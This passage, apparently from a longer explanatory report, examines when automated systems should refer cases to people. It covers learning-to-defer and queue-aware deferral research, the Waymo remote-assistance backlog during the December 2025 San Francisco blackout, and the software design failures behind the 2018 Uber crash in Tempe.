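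The index policy had clearly lower costs. A paired t-test, which compares each participant's results under the two policies, gave t = 25.6, a value that chance would almost never produce. Kaza and colleagues also report t = 4.99 for what they call a worst case. As they describe it, however, that test adds a standard deviation to the blind policy's mean cost and subtracts one from the index policy's, which favours the index policy and is the reverse of a real worst case. The t values measure how consistent the advantage was across participants, not its size. The machine decided about three quarters of the objects in each round regardless of the participant, which would make the results more uniform. In simulations with 25 sets of costs and error rates, the index policy always cost at least 15 percent less than the blind one.

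Random selection is a weak baseline, though. Kaza and colleagues also simulated a policy that always refers the same number of objects but chooses them by their index, and it did almost as well as the full method. Nearly all of the simulated gain therefore came from choosing the right objects rather than from adjusting their number to each batch. A control room could keep its operators' workload steady with almost no loss in performance. Since all three policies used the operator's workload-dependent rates, neither the experiment nor the simulations show how much a designer gains by measuring those rates.

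### If operators know that the machine referred the case

Kaza and colleagues assume that operators judge a referred object as they would any other, on the grounds that operators lack time. Participants' hit and false alarm rates were similar in both experiments, which fits the assumption. But the participants followed a fixed decision tree, which left them little room to react to a referral.

People with more discretion do react to knowing that the model has referred a case, but the effect varies. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians missed more needed treatments when they knew that the model had abstained, whereas Bondi and colleagues found that people judged wildlife photographs more accurately when they knew about a referral. If radar operators' miss rate rose by 11 percentage points, as the clinicians' did, the extra misses would add 0.3 × 0.11 × 12, or about 0.40, to the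 operator's expected cost at a probability of 0.3, halving the index under the heavy load from 0.80 to 0.40. The remedy is to measure operators' rates on referred cases while showing them the message they will see in practice.

An ideal operator would consider the fact that an object was referred. In Kaza and colleagues' illustration, 20 percent of all objects are hostile. To minimise the harm from errors, an operator should call an object hostile only if what they see is at least 2.7 times as likely for a hostile object as for a harmless one. If 40 percent of the referred objects are hostile, that ratio falls to 1. An operator who ignores the referral would require too much evidence and miss hostile objects.

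As in breast screening, an adjustment of this size is right only if the operator's evidence is separate from the machine's. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists wrongly treated the AI's predictions and their own information as independent. They also gave the predictions too little weight, and seeing them did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. Their performance did improve when they received contextual information that the AI lacked. This supports referring cases where people have additional information, as the operators did in Kaza and colleagues' second experiment.

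### Referring cases where the person is better

The referral index compares the operator with the machine, but uses the same operator rates for every hostile object and every harmless one. "Learning to defer" lets the comparison vary with the kind of case. David Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018, and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed it further in 2020. The training data contain the correct answer and a person's decision for each case. From these, the program learns a classifier and a rejector, which chooses whether the machine or the person decides. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) summarises the training as minimising the sum of the machine's errors on the cases it keeps, the person's errors on the referred cases, and a penalty for asking the person.

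The result can differ greatly from referring the least certain cases. In this invented example, there are 100 objects of each kind, and the operator has time for 100 in total.

| Kind of object | Machine is right | Operator is right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% |
| B | 85% | 98% |
| C | 97% | 95% |

The machine alone gets 242 of the 300 objects right. If it refers kind A, where it is least certain, the total falls to 237. If it refers kind B, the total rises to 255, although the machine is fairly confident about those objects.

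Training both parts together also lets the classifier concentrate on the cases it will keep. If a small model cannot learn to recognise both drones and airliners, it may be best to leave one of them entirely to people. But the best combination can be hard to find. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues show in *Who Should Predict?* that earlier methods can fail to find a combination with few errors even when one exists.

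People sometimes cannot help with the cases that are difficult for a machine. For *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) collected 1,640 written statements about plans for the coming week. Some writers described their own plans, while others pretended that a stranger's plans were theirs. A program trained on four fifths of the statements correctly classified 69 percent of the rest as true or false. Another 586 people judged the same statements, each in one of three conditions. Those who worked without the program were right 50 percent of the time. Those who saw its score and could overrule it were right 51 percent of the time. Those who could move the score by no more than ten points out of 100 were right 67 percent of the time, slightly less often than the program alone.

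Kleinberg and Verschuere then looked at the borderline statements, to which the program had given a probability of lying close to 50 percent.

| Program's probability of a lie | Statements | Program alone | People alone | People who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45–55% | 101 | 56% | 47% | 49% |
| 40–60% | 180 | 62% | 53% | 55% |

If the program had referred the 180 statements in the wider band, overall accuracy would have fallen from 69 to about 64 percent. The confidence intervals for the program and the people overlap, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but there is no sign of a gain. A system that had used these people's answers to learn when to defer should have referred no statements to them.

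The study establishes that a machine's uncertainty is no evidence that a person can do better. It does not show that a machine's borderline cases are especially hard for people, because these judges performed at chance across all the statements. They tended to believe what they read, recognising 78 percent of the true statements but only 24 percent of the lies.

It also shows how easy it is to overestimate how well people and machines complement each other. People working alone were right on 55 of the 100 statements that the program got wrong. Picking whichever of the two was right each time, with hindsight, would give 86 percent accuracy. But replacing the people with coin tosses would give nearly 85 percent, and no rejector could learn to predict which tosses would come out right.

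For some cases, neither the machine nor the person knows the answer. *A²C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024) considers this problem in computer security, where analysts meet attacks that nobody has seen before. On a set of network intrusion records, the classifier alone scored 33 percent, and referral to a simulated expert raised this only to 35 percent. When the expert and a second AI system investigated the unresolved cases together, the score rose to as much as 96 percent. Because the expert was simulated, this figure is weak evidence of what real analysts would achieve. But the small gain from ordinary referral shows that a second decision-maker adds little when they lack the same knowledge as the classifier.

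Learning to defer also depends on records of how people decide, and those records can become outdated. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most methods learn their rule once, from past expert decisions. If the experts made those decisions in ordinary work, the records measure their unaided accuracy u_r, which may differ from h once referrals begin. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* accounts for fatigue, one cause of this difference, by basing each referral on how many cases the person has already handled and setting upper and lower limits on each person's total workload. Kaza and colleagues' participants rested between rounds, so their rates reflect hurry but not fatigue that builds up over many cases. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a method that keeps learning while experts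 come and go and their accuracy changes, in the extreme case switching between perfect and random.

### When referred cases wait in a queue

The radar operators Kaza and colleagues describe get a new batch of cases every two minutes. In many other settings, such as content moderation on social media, unfinished cases wait, and a referral can delay every case behind it. Lykouris and Weng cite 2023 figures for Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer.

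Platforms commonly estimate how harmful a post is and set two thresholds. They remove posts above the upper one, keep posts below the lower one and send those in between to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng identify two weaknesses in this method. First, an average harm between the thresholds does not always mean that a review is worthwhile. If every post of some type is very slightly harmful, the platform can remove them all without a review. If nine in ten posts of another type are harmless but the tenth is very harmful, their average may lie well below the lower threshold, yet reviewing them would prevent much more harm. Second, the thresholds stay fixed when the number of posts or reviewers changes, so the platform sends too many posts when reviewers are overloaded and too few when they have time to spare.

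Their alternative refers a post when

weight × r × ℓ ≥ the number of posts of the same type already waiting.

Here r is the expected harm per unit of time from the machine's better verdict, whether that means leaving a harmful post up or taking a harmless one down, and ℓ is how long people will keep viewing the post. The weight sets how much harm justifies lengthening the queue. With the settings in Lykouris and Weng's simulation, r is about 0.08 for a type of post that is usually harmless and 0.35 for a type close to the boundary between harmful and harmless. With ℓ at 500 and a weight of 1/30, chosen here for illustration, the rule would refer a post of the first type only if at most one such post is waiting, and a post of the second type only if at most five are.

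The simulated reviewers could never keep up with all the posts, and their number regularly dropped from nine to two. Lykouris and Weng compared each policy with a benchmark that had the same limited staff but no waiting times. Their own rule stayed close to this benchmark. Policies that ignored the queue did much worse, and the gap grew the longer posts stayed in circulation. This was true even of a policy that adjusted its referrals to the current number of reviewers and the rate of new posts, but not to the number of posts waiting.

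The machine also learns from reviewers' labels, and a queue can prevent it from getting them. In another simulation, 95 percent of one type of post was harmful, but posts of a second type stayed in circulation ten times as long and always had the longer queue. Under a standard learning rule, reviewers never saw a post of the first type, so the machine never learned to remove that type. Lykouris and Weng solved this by reserving one priority place in the queue for posts whose labels the machine would learn most from.

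*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for when a language model should pass a question to an expert. The system can estimate its confidence by generating several answers and counting how many agree. The ideal rule has the same form as Chow's, but the penalty for a referral includes the delay it causes. As the queue grows, the confidence threshold falls, and the system refers only the questions it is less sure about.

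The threshold for referring the last question of the day is easy to calculate. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.05 for an expert's review and 0.01 for each unit of waiting time, and a single expert has a 50 percent chance of finishing a case in each unit of time. If the queue is empty, the system should refer the question when the model's answer has less than a 94 percent chance of being right. The threshold falls to 76 percent with nine questions waiting and 56 percent with nineteen. Earlier in the day, the threshold for a queue of the same length is the same or lower, because a referral can also delay questions that have yet to arrive.

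When Saketos and colleagues tested their method on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference if experts answered each question before the next one arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs low when they were slower. Their method starts with a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, so it refers more cases at first. If it started with too high an estimate at some confidence level, it might refer none of the cases at that level and never get the expert answers needed to correct the estimate.

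Both queueing models assume that experts are always right, however long the queue, but Kaza and colleagues' results suggest that they are not when they have to hurry. If reviewers rush to clear a backlog, the threshold should fall further than Saketos and colleagues' rule implies, because each referral then reduces accuracy as well as taking time. Lykouris and Weng leave open how to schedule reviewers who make mistakes.

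All of these rules respond to a backlog by leaving more cases to the machine. That is reasonable when the machine has a usable verdict for every case, as it does for posts and radar tracks. When it has no usable verdict, people cannot hand cases back to it, and in a sudden surge every request waits under the default action.

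## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout: many requests for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in the city, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so they could usually determine when to cross without help. But cars still stopped at dark intersections to wait for a person to confirm that they could cross, and so many sent requests at once that the answers arrived late.

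### How a robotaxi gets help

When a car's software cannot reliably determine how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote assistance agent. The question might be which lane a row of oddly placed cones is meant to close. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and view a three-dimensional model of what the car has detected around it. The agent can then answer the question, request a particular lane, or propose a path.

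The software controls the car throughout, including steering and braking. It checks the agent's advice against what the sensors detect and may reject it. Waymo gave more detail in a February 2026 letter that Senator Markey's office published. Answers take seconds on average, and the software resolves most questions itself before an agent replies. The car sends some requests only as an extra check, even though it could confidently proceed. If the connection fails, the car can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over.

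Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes the idea that agents merely advise. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he calls them drivers "in a very real sense". Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) describes a US National Transportation Safety Board case in which an agent mistakenly told a car to continue past a school bus with its lights flashing. Senator Markey's office cites a board investigation of a Waymo car as a reason to doubt that the software always ignores dangerous advice.

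In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). After each answer, the agent returns to a shared pool and takes a request from another car. Waymo plans staffing based on the frequency of requests by city and time of day, and on forecasts of trips and mileage. Agents handle only the types of request they have trained for, so the number available for any one type may be well below 70.

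### The afternoon of 20 December

Fortune reported that the blackout began with a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E and that about 130,000 homes and businesses lost power. The most detailed timeline comes from Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services.

Some signals were dark as early as noon, and for several hours the cars crossed those intersections without notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above the usual level. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars stayed stopped at intersections until an agent replied. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or sending them to depots. It resumed service the next day.

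Waymo has not explained why the requests surged five hours after the first signals failed. The sun set shortly before 5 p.m. that day, so darkness may have made the cars less certain, but this is a guess.

City officials had trouble reaching Waymo that evening. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called its chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the streets, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

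Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area for at least part of the time. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or longer and counted as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. This is consistent with the Transportation Authority's count of at least 63 retrievals. The Authority also stated that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 were in the area, so it probably confused stops with cars. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the filing does not show how many cars were waiting for an agent at a dark signal.

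Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, emphasises that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This number is not enough to work out the coverage, because Waymo did not say how many of those crossings an agent had to confirm. It is also a poor measure of the harm, which depended on where the other cars stopped and for how long.

### A backlog or a broken connection?

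In the first days, experts told the press they suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile network and with it the cars' link to the agents. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, listed that possibility and two others. The cars might have rejected the agents' suggestions, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were more than its agents could handle.

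Waymo says that the spike in requests created a backlog, and that its confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. If the cars behaved as Waymo describes, a broken connection might have caused less obstruction than a slow answer, because a car that loses contact looks for a place to pull over, while a connected car stayed where it was as it waited.

Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said it should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have problems, which by Waymo's timeline was about 55 minutes before it did. By 5 p.m. Waymo knew that the blackout was large and had reached its own buildings, though it could reply that its cars had coped well all afternoon. Missy Cummings,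 a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, was more critical of the planning. She told Axios, "This is not an edge case," since power failures are common in California.

### Why staffing for average demand fails

Suppose that requests arrive at an average of 10 a minute, and that ten agents can each answer two a minute, or 20 in total. These numbers, like all those in this example, are invented, because Waymo has not published its request rates. If the cars become unsure independently of one another, the number of requests in a minute follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of unrelated events. More than 20 requests would arrive in about one minute out of 600, and the agents would soon catch up. Thirty or more would arrive in the same minute about once every seven or eight years.

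During a blackout, the cars' requests for help are no longer independent. The cars run the same software and meet the same dark signals, so whatever makes one car unsure makes many others unsure too. Thirty requests a minute can then arrive for as long as the signals stay dark, and the queue grows by ten every minute.

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
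| 5 | 50 | 2.5 minutes |
| 30 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 55 | 550 | 27.5 minutes |

The agents in this example work as fast as before, so the wait comes entirely from the queue. The wait would be longer if the agents also became less accurate under a heavy load, as the radar operators did, and had to correct their mistakes.

The timing of extra help matters as well as the amount. Five more agents at the start would have prevented any queue. If the same five join after half an hour, the team can answer 30 requests a minute, which only matches the arrivals, so the 300 requests already waiting remain and each new one waits ten minutes. Clearing the queue in the next 15 minutes would take 25 agents in total. If requests instead fell back to 10 a minute after half an hour, the original ten agents would need another half hour to catch up.

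In a real queue, a waiting car does not send the same request again, so the fleet's limited size slows the queue's growth. But a stalled car blocks other traffic, and cars stuck behind it may need help too.

### Stopping as the default action

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state a self-driving car puts itself in when it cannot or should not continue a trip. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, gives an automated pullover as an example in its letter to Markey. Motional, another developer, says that if remote help cannot resolve the problem, its car stays in this condition, if necessary until field staff arrive.

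For one car, stopping is usually a sensible default. Wrongly entering an intersection can kill someone, while standing still for a minute mostly annoys other drivers, who can go round the car. But the harm from a stopped car depends on how many others have stopped nearby. On a street with two lanes in one direction, one stopped car leaves a lane open, but a second may block the road. A group of stopped cars can therefore block an ambulance even when stopping is the safest choice for each car.

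The cars can also block one another. A resident told Fortune that five Waymos had crowded the intersection outside his apartment. Smith notes that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. For example, three cars might be stopped in a line, with the last car's request first in the queue. An agent spends half a minute confirming that the last car may cross, but this frees no car, because the two in front still block it. By the time they move, the traffic has changed, and the last car may have to send another request.

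Smith has argued for years that the industry standard for the minimal risk condition should set minimum requirements for what qualifies. A car that just pauses in a travel lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation, which relies on a person being ready to take over. Under a stricter default for confirmation requests, the car could wait briefly, pull over if no answer came, and send the request again from the kerb. It would still lose time, but the lane would stay open. This only works where the car can reach a free stretch of kerb, so it would have to stop waiting for an answer before it entered the intersection.

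### New rules and new stoppages in 2026

At a regulatory conference on 9 January, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it voluntarily released the number of stops, but told the commission that the event raised no safety issue for the commission's new rules to address. At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised and described changes to its software, more training for the people who answer its emergency line, and a system for ranking urgent problems. It would not disclose the ratio of agents to cars or when it would have more capacity.

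Since 1 July, California law has required operators of driverless cars to maintain an emergency telephone line for officials and a two-way voice link in each car. A person must answer the line within 30 seconds. If officials order driverless cars to avoid an area in an emergency, the company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes. These rules address the difficulty of reaching Waymo on the night of the blackout, but they would not by themselves shorten the queue of requests from its cars.

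Three days after the law took effect, a fireworks show drew more than 100,000 people to San Francisco's waterfront. Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic and trapped shuttle buses, according to News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026). Some reportedly ran out of battery power, and tow trucks took hours to reach them through the same congestion, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. Lurie asked the state to make operators prove that their cars could cope with such events before deploying them at scale. In October, the city kept robotaxis out of part of the waterfront for three days during Fleet Week.

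In July, the federal road safety agency reported "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers and asked the companies for solutions. On 30 September, California's governor signed a broader law, *SB 1246* (GovBuddy, 2026). From July 2028, operators must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions they identify in their own planning. They must also have enough staff to respond immediately to every request, except when a wider telecommunications failure breaks the connection. In a fleetwide failure, they must tell local authorities where their cars are and send technicians to any they cannot recover remotely.

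The next stoppage came on 18 November, when Waymo cars stalled on flooded streets in San Francisco and the company paused its service at about 11 a.m., as Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports. No published account shows that agents had a backlog that day or on 4 July, but on both days a single cause stopped several cars.

### What each remedy costs

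The most direct remedy is to let the car act on its own classification more often. In the queue example, cutting requests from 30 to 15 a minute during the surge would bring them within the agents' capacity and prevent a backlog. Saketos and colleagues' rule for language models similarly refers fewer questions as the queue grows. The drawback is that nobody catches the car's mistakes when it acts without confirmation. If glare hides a working red light and the software classifies the signal as dark, a confirmation check could prevent a collision.

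Waymo's cars have made both kinds of error in floods. In May 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some had driven into flooded roads in Texas, and it tightened its restrictions on driving in bad weather. In November, its cars stopped on flooded streets and blocked traffic. The new restrictions may have had nothing to do with that, but a company that makes its cars more cautious to keep them out of floodwater should expect them to stop and block traffic more often.

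Waymo's main changes after the blackout were to give its cars more authority to proceed on their own and to detect blackouts from requests across the fleet. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as having a blackout. Cars there receive that information and need fewer confirmations. This takes less work than having agents answer the same question hundreds of times, and it combines evidence from many cars. A single car that reports a dark signal may have misread the light, but fifty reports from the same district make a blackout much more likely.

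A shared answer can be wrong for many cars at once. When power returns to part of a marked region, cars set too strongly to treat signals as dark could misread working ones. The alert also detects only a cause that Waymo has already encountered. A more general alert would monitor queue length and the number of stopped cars in each district, whatever the reason. It would give more false alarms, and staff would have to find the cause before they could send the cars useful information.

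Priority rules can reduce the harm a queue causes, though they add no capacity. A car in front of a fire station should come before one already at the kerb, and a car at the head of a blocked line should come before those behind it. To rank requests this way, the company has to know where every car is and what it is blocking, and information from the fire department about its routes would help. Low-priority cars wait longer, possibly with passengers inside, so their requests also need some limit on the wait.

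Reserve staff can help whatever causes the surge in requests, provided that the connection works. Cummings told Reuters that she wants federal rules to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (*Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). Keeping reserve staff means paying trained people who have little to do on most days. If an earthquake made 800 cars send a request in the same minute, the ten agents in the example would be busy for 40 minutes. Answering all 800 requests within two minutes would take 200 agents, while the normal load of 10 requests a minute needs only five.

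An early version of the California law would have required one remote worker for every three cars. Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that a fixed ratio ignores how often cars ask for help. The objection is fair for ordinary days, since cars that rarely ask need little staff, but the average frequency of requests is an equally poor guide to the staff needed in a blackout. The signed law requires companies to respond immediately, which is closer to what matters, though its effect will depend on whether regulators expect companies to do so in a citywide emergency.

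A company can also reduce its fleet to match the number of remote staff available. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, calls in more staff or moves work to another centre. Running fewer cars limits the number of possible requests for help, but it also leaves some people without a ride when they may have few alternatives. San Francisco's trains and light rail also cut their service during the blackout.

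The most extreme version of this is to withdraw all the cars. *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, with more storms forecast and before the roads flooded. Storms are forecast days ahead, so the cars can reach their depots on open roads. Blackouts and earthquakes usually come without warning, so cars already on the street must find somewhere to park or drive back through the same dark intersections to depots that may also have no power.

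## The Uber crash in Tempe: an object the software kept reclassifying

When Waymo's software had low confidence at dark traffic signals, its cars stopped and requested help. The Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 continued at nearly 45 mph while its software changed its classification of her several times in just over four seconds. The software alerted the person in the driver's seat only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

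The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's self-driving unit had fitted with its own software, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the woman, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The most detailed account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

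### The last six seconds

The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" (unknown), but it never labelled the woman as a pedestrian. The table follows the NTSB's timeline. The last column, calculated from the recorded speeds, shows the constant deceleration needed to stop the car before it reached her, in units of g (the acceleration due to gravity).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Braking needed to stop |
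|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | 0.18 g |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | 0.20 g |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 0.25 g |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car | 0.27 g |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | 0.28 to 0.39 g |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 0.41 g |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | 0.42 g |
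| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | 0.70 g |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | 0.85 g |

Uber had limited automatic braking to 0.71 g, although the car could have braked at about 0.92 g on that road. Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so reaching 0.71 g took 1.4 seconds. Even within these limits, the car could have stopped in time if it had started braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, which was 3.4 seconds after the radar first detected the pedestrian.

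At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman to the right. At 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so and registered an emergency. This triggered "action suppression", a one-second pause in which the software held off braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began. When the pause ended, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, having slowed a little only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

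### How a new label erased her movement

To predict where an object would go, the software combined its earlier positions with a goal that depended on its label. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It then had only one position and no measured movement, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the label lasted long enough for the software to collect new positions, it applied the goal for a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted travel along the left lane. It did not predict in either case that the pedestrian would cross in front of the car.

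Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software assigned no goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians who were not at a crosswalk. It had to rely on their observed movement to predict that they would cross, and could do so only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such people.

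Each new label replaced the last one in the software, but the repeated changes were good evidence that it could not classify the object. The endoscopists in the study by Reverberi and colleagues seem to have interpreted unstable labels this way, and a program could do the same by counting label changes. Its designers would need road data to set the threshold, because labels may also change repeatedly on harmless objects, and the NTSB does not report how often that happened.

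The software could abstain by labelling an object "other". But it gave these objects no goal and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path. By default, therefore, the car carried on as if an unknown object would not move. Some clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues may have made a similar mistake when they took a missing score to mean that a disease was absent.

### Acting without a label

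A usable "unknown object" state would have kept the woman's position, speed and direction each time the software changed her label. The road dimensions in the NTSB report allow a rough estimate of the speed it would have recorded. When the radar first detected her, she was about 10 feet from the median kerb, and the middle of the car's lane was about 40 feet from it. She covered those 30 feet in 5.6 seconds, or about 5.4 feet per second.

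The lidar had detected her at 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact. If the software had connected those two positions, it could have estimated her speed and predicted that she would be near the middle of the car's lane when the car arrived. An error of one foot per second in her speed would have shifted the predicted position by about four feet, still within the 13.6-foot-wide lane. Stopping in time from 4.2 seconds away would have required only 0.25 g of braking, about a third of what Uber allowed.

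None of this depends on whether the object is a person, a bicycle or a shopping trolley. A label still helps predict changes of direction, since a pedestrian, unlike a lorry, can turn round on the spot. But when the label is uncertain, the software can allow for several possible paths and slow the car if one of them crosses its own.

Slowing early also gives the sensors more time to identify the object. The more harm needless braking does, the more likely a collision must be to justify it. Suppose that the harm from a needless gentle slowdown is 1, from needless hard braking 50 and from hitting someone 5,000, and that either kind of braking would prevent the collision. Gentle braking is then worthwhile when the probability of a collision is above about 1 in 5,000, and hard braking when it is above about 1 in 100. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would justify gentle braking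 on much weaker evidence than an emergency stop.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to consider that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. It then ran a newer version on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version contained other changes too, so the result does not show how much keeping the positions contributed. Uber also knew which case the software had to handle when it ran this test.

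### False braking and missed hazards

Uber introduced the one-second pause because it was concerned that the software would detect nonexistent hazards and make the car brake or swerve violently. Unnecessary braking can also injure people. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed sudden braking.

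The one-second pause was a poor solution because, in most real emergencies, the car would not brake hard even after it ended. The software registered an emergency only when braking within the set limits could no longer prevent a collision. When the pause ended, the car braked up to those limits if that would now prevent a collision. Otherwise it slowed only gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. After another second of driving towards the hazard, braking within the limits would seldom be enough unless the hazard had moved or had never existed.

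In this crash, though, removing the pause alone would have let braking start 1.2 seconds before impact, and braking built up so slowly that the impact speed would have fallen only from 39 mph to between 30 and 35. Uber later allowed braking to build up four times as fast, which would have lowered the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. The software lost more time in the preceding four seconds, when it tracked an object without predicting its path.

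Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The car's warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and its brakes would have engaged 1.4 seconds before impact. The simulated car avoided her in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, but a separate track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

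When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the pause and kept Volvo's systems on. It reported no increase in false hard braking. But it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, where a car needs less than a third of the stopping distance it needs at 45, so the result is weak evidence of how often the car would brake needlessly at the speed of the crash.

### The operator had no early signal

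Warning the operator would have been less risky than braking, since a false warning would not endanger the cars behind. If the warning had sounded 3.8 seconds before impact, when the label began to alternate, the operator would have had about 2.6 seconds to look up, see the woman and brake fully. An alert at the start of the pause would have been almost useless, because full braking had to begin within about a tenth of a second. Alerts for every unstable label could be so frequent that operators ignored them, so a designer would want to limit them to objects that might enter the car's path.

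The operator had reason to expect a warning. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software had sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and she had taken control within three seconds. Uber's design gave an alert when the software disengaged but not when it first detected an emergency, so the car could be heading for someone without any alert.

She was also watching a television show on her phone. According to the NTSB, she looked down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. In the almost three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. The last glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds, nearly all the time in which an alert or a view of the road could have helped.

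The NTSB concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car left a curve 243 feet before the crash site, and the NTSB estimates that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point could have stopped in time. This estimate is cautious, because the car needed about 70 feet to stop, which left 173 feet, or about 2.6 seconds, before braking had to begin. But people who supervise a car react more slowly than people who drive one, and according to a review on the website Visual Expert, almost all studies find that their reactions slow further the longer the automation drives.

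### Why people miss rare failures

Watching the road is not always enough to prevent a crash either. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports on three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers used highly reliable automation that failed to deal with an obstacle. After 30 minutes of automated driving, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) still crashed while looking at the obstacle. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes.

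The drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand that they had to act. The NTSB based its conclusion about an attentive operator on the time available, so this finding weakens it. Uber's operators had at least three weeks of training and practised for such hazards, so they might have done better than the drivers on the track. But the operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, so she had far more experience of the automation working than 30 minutes could give.

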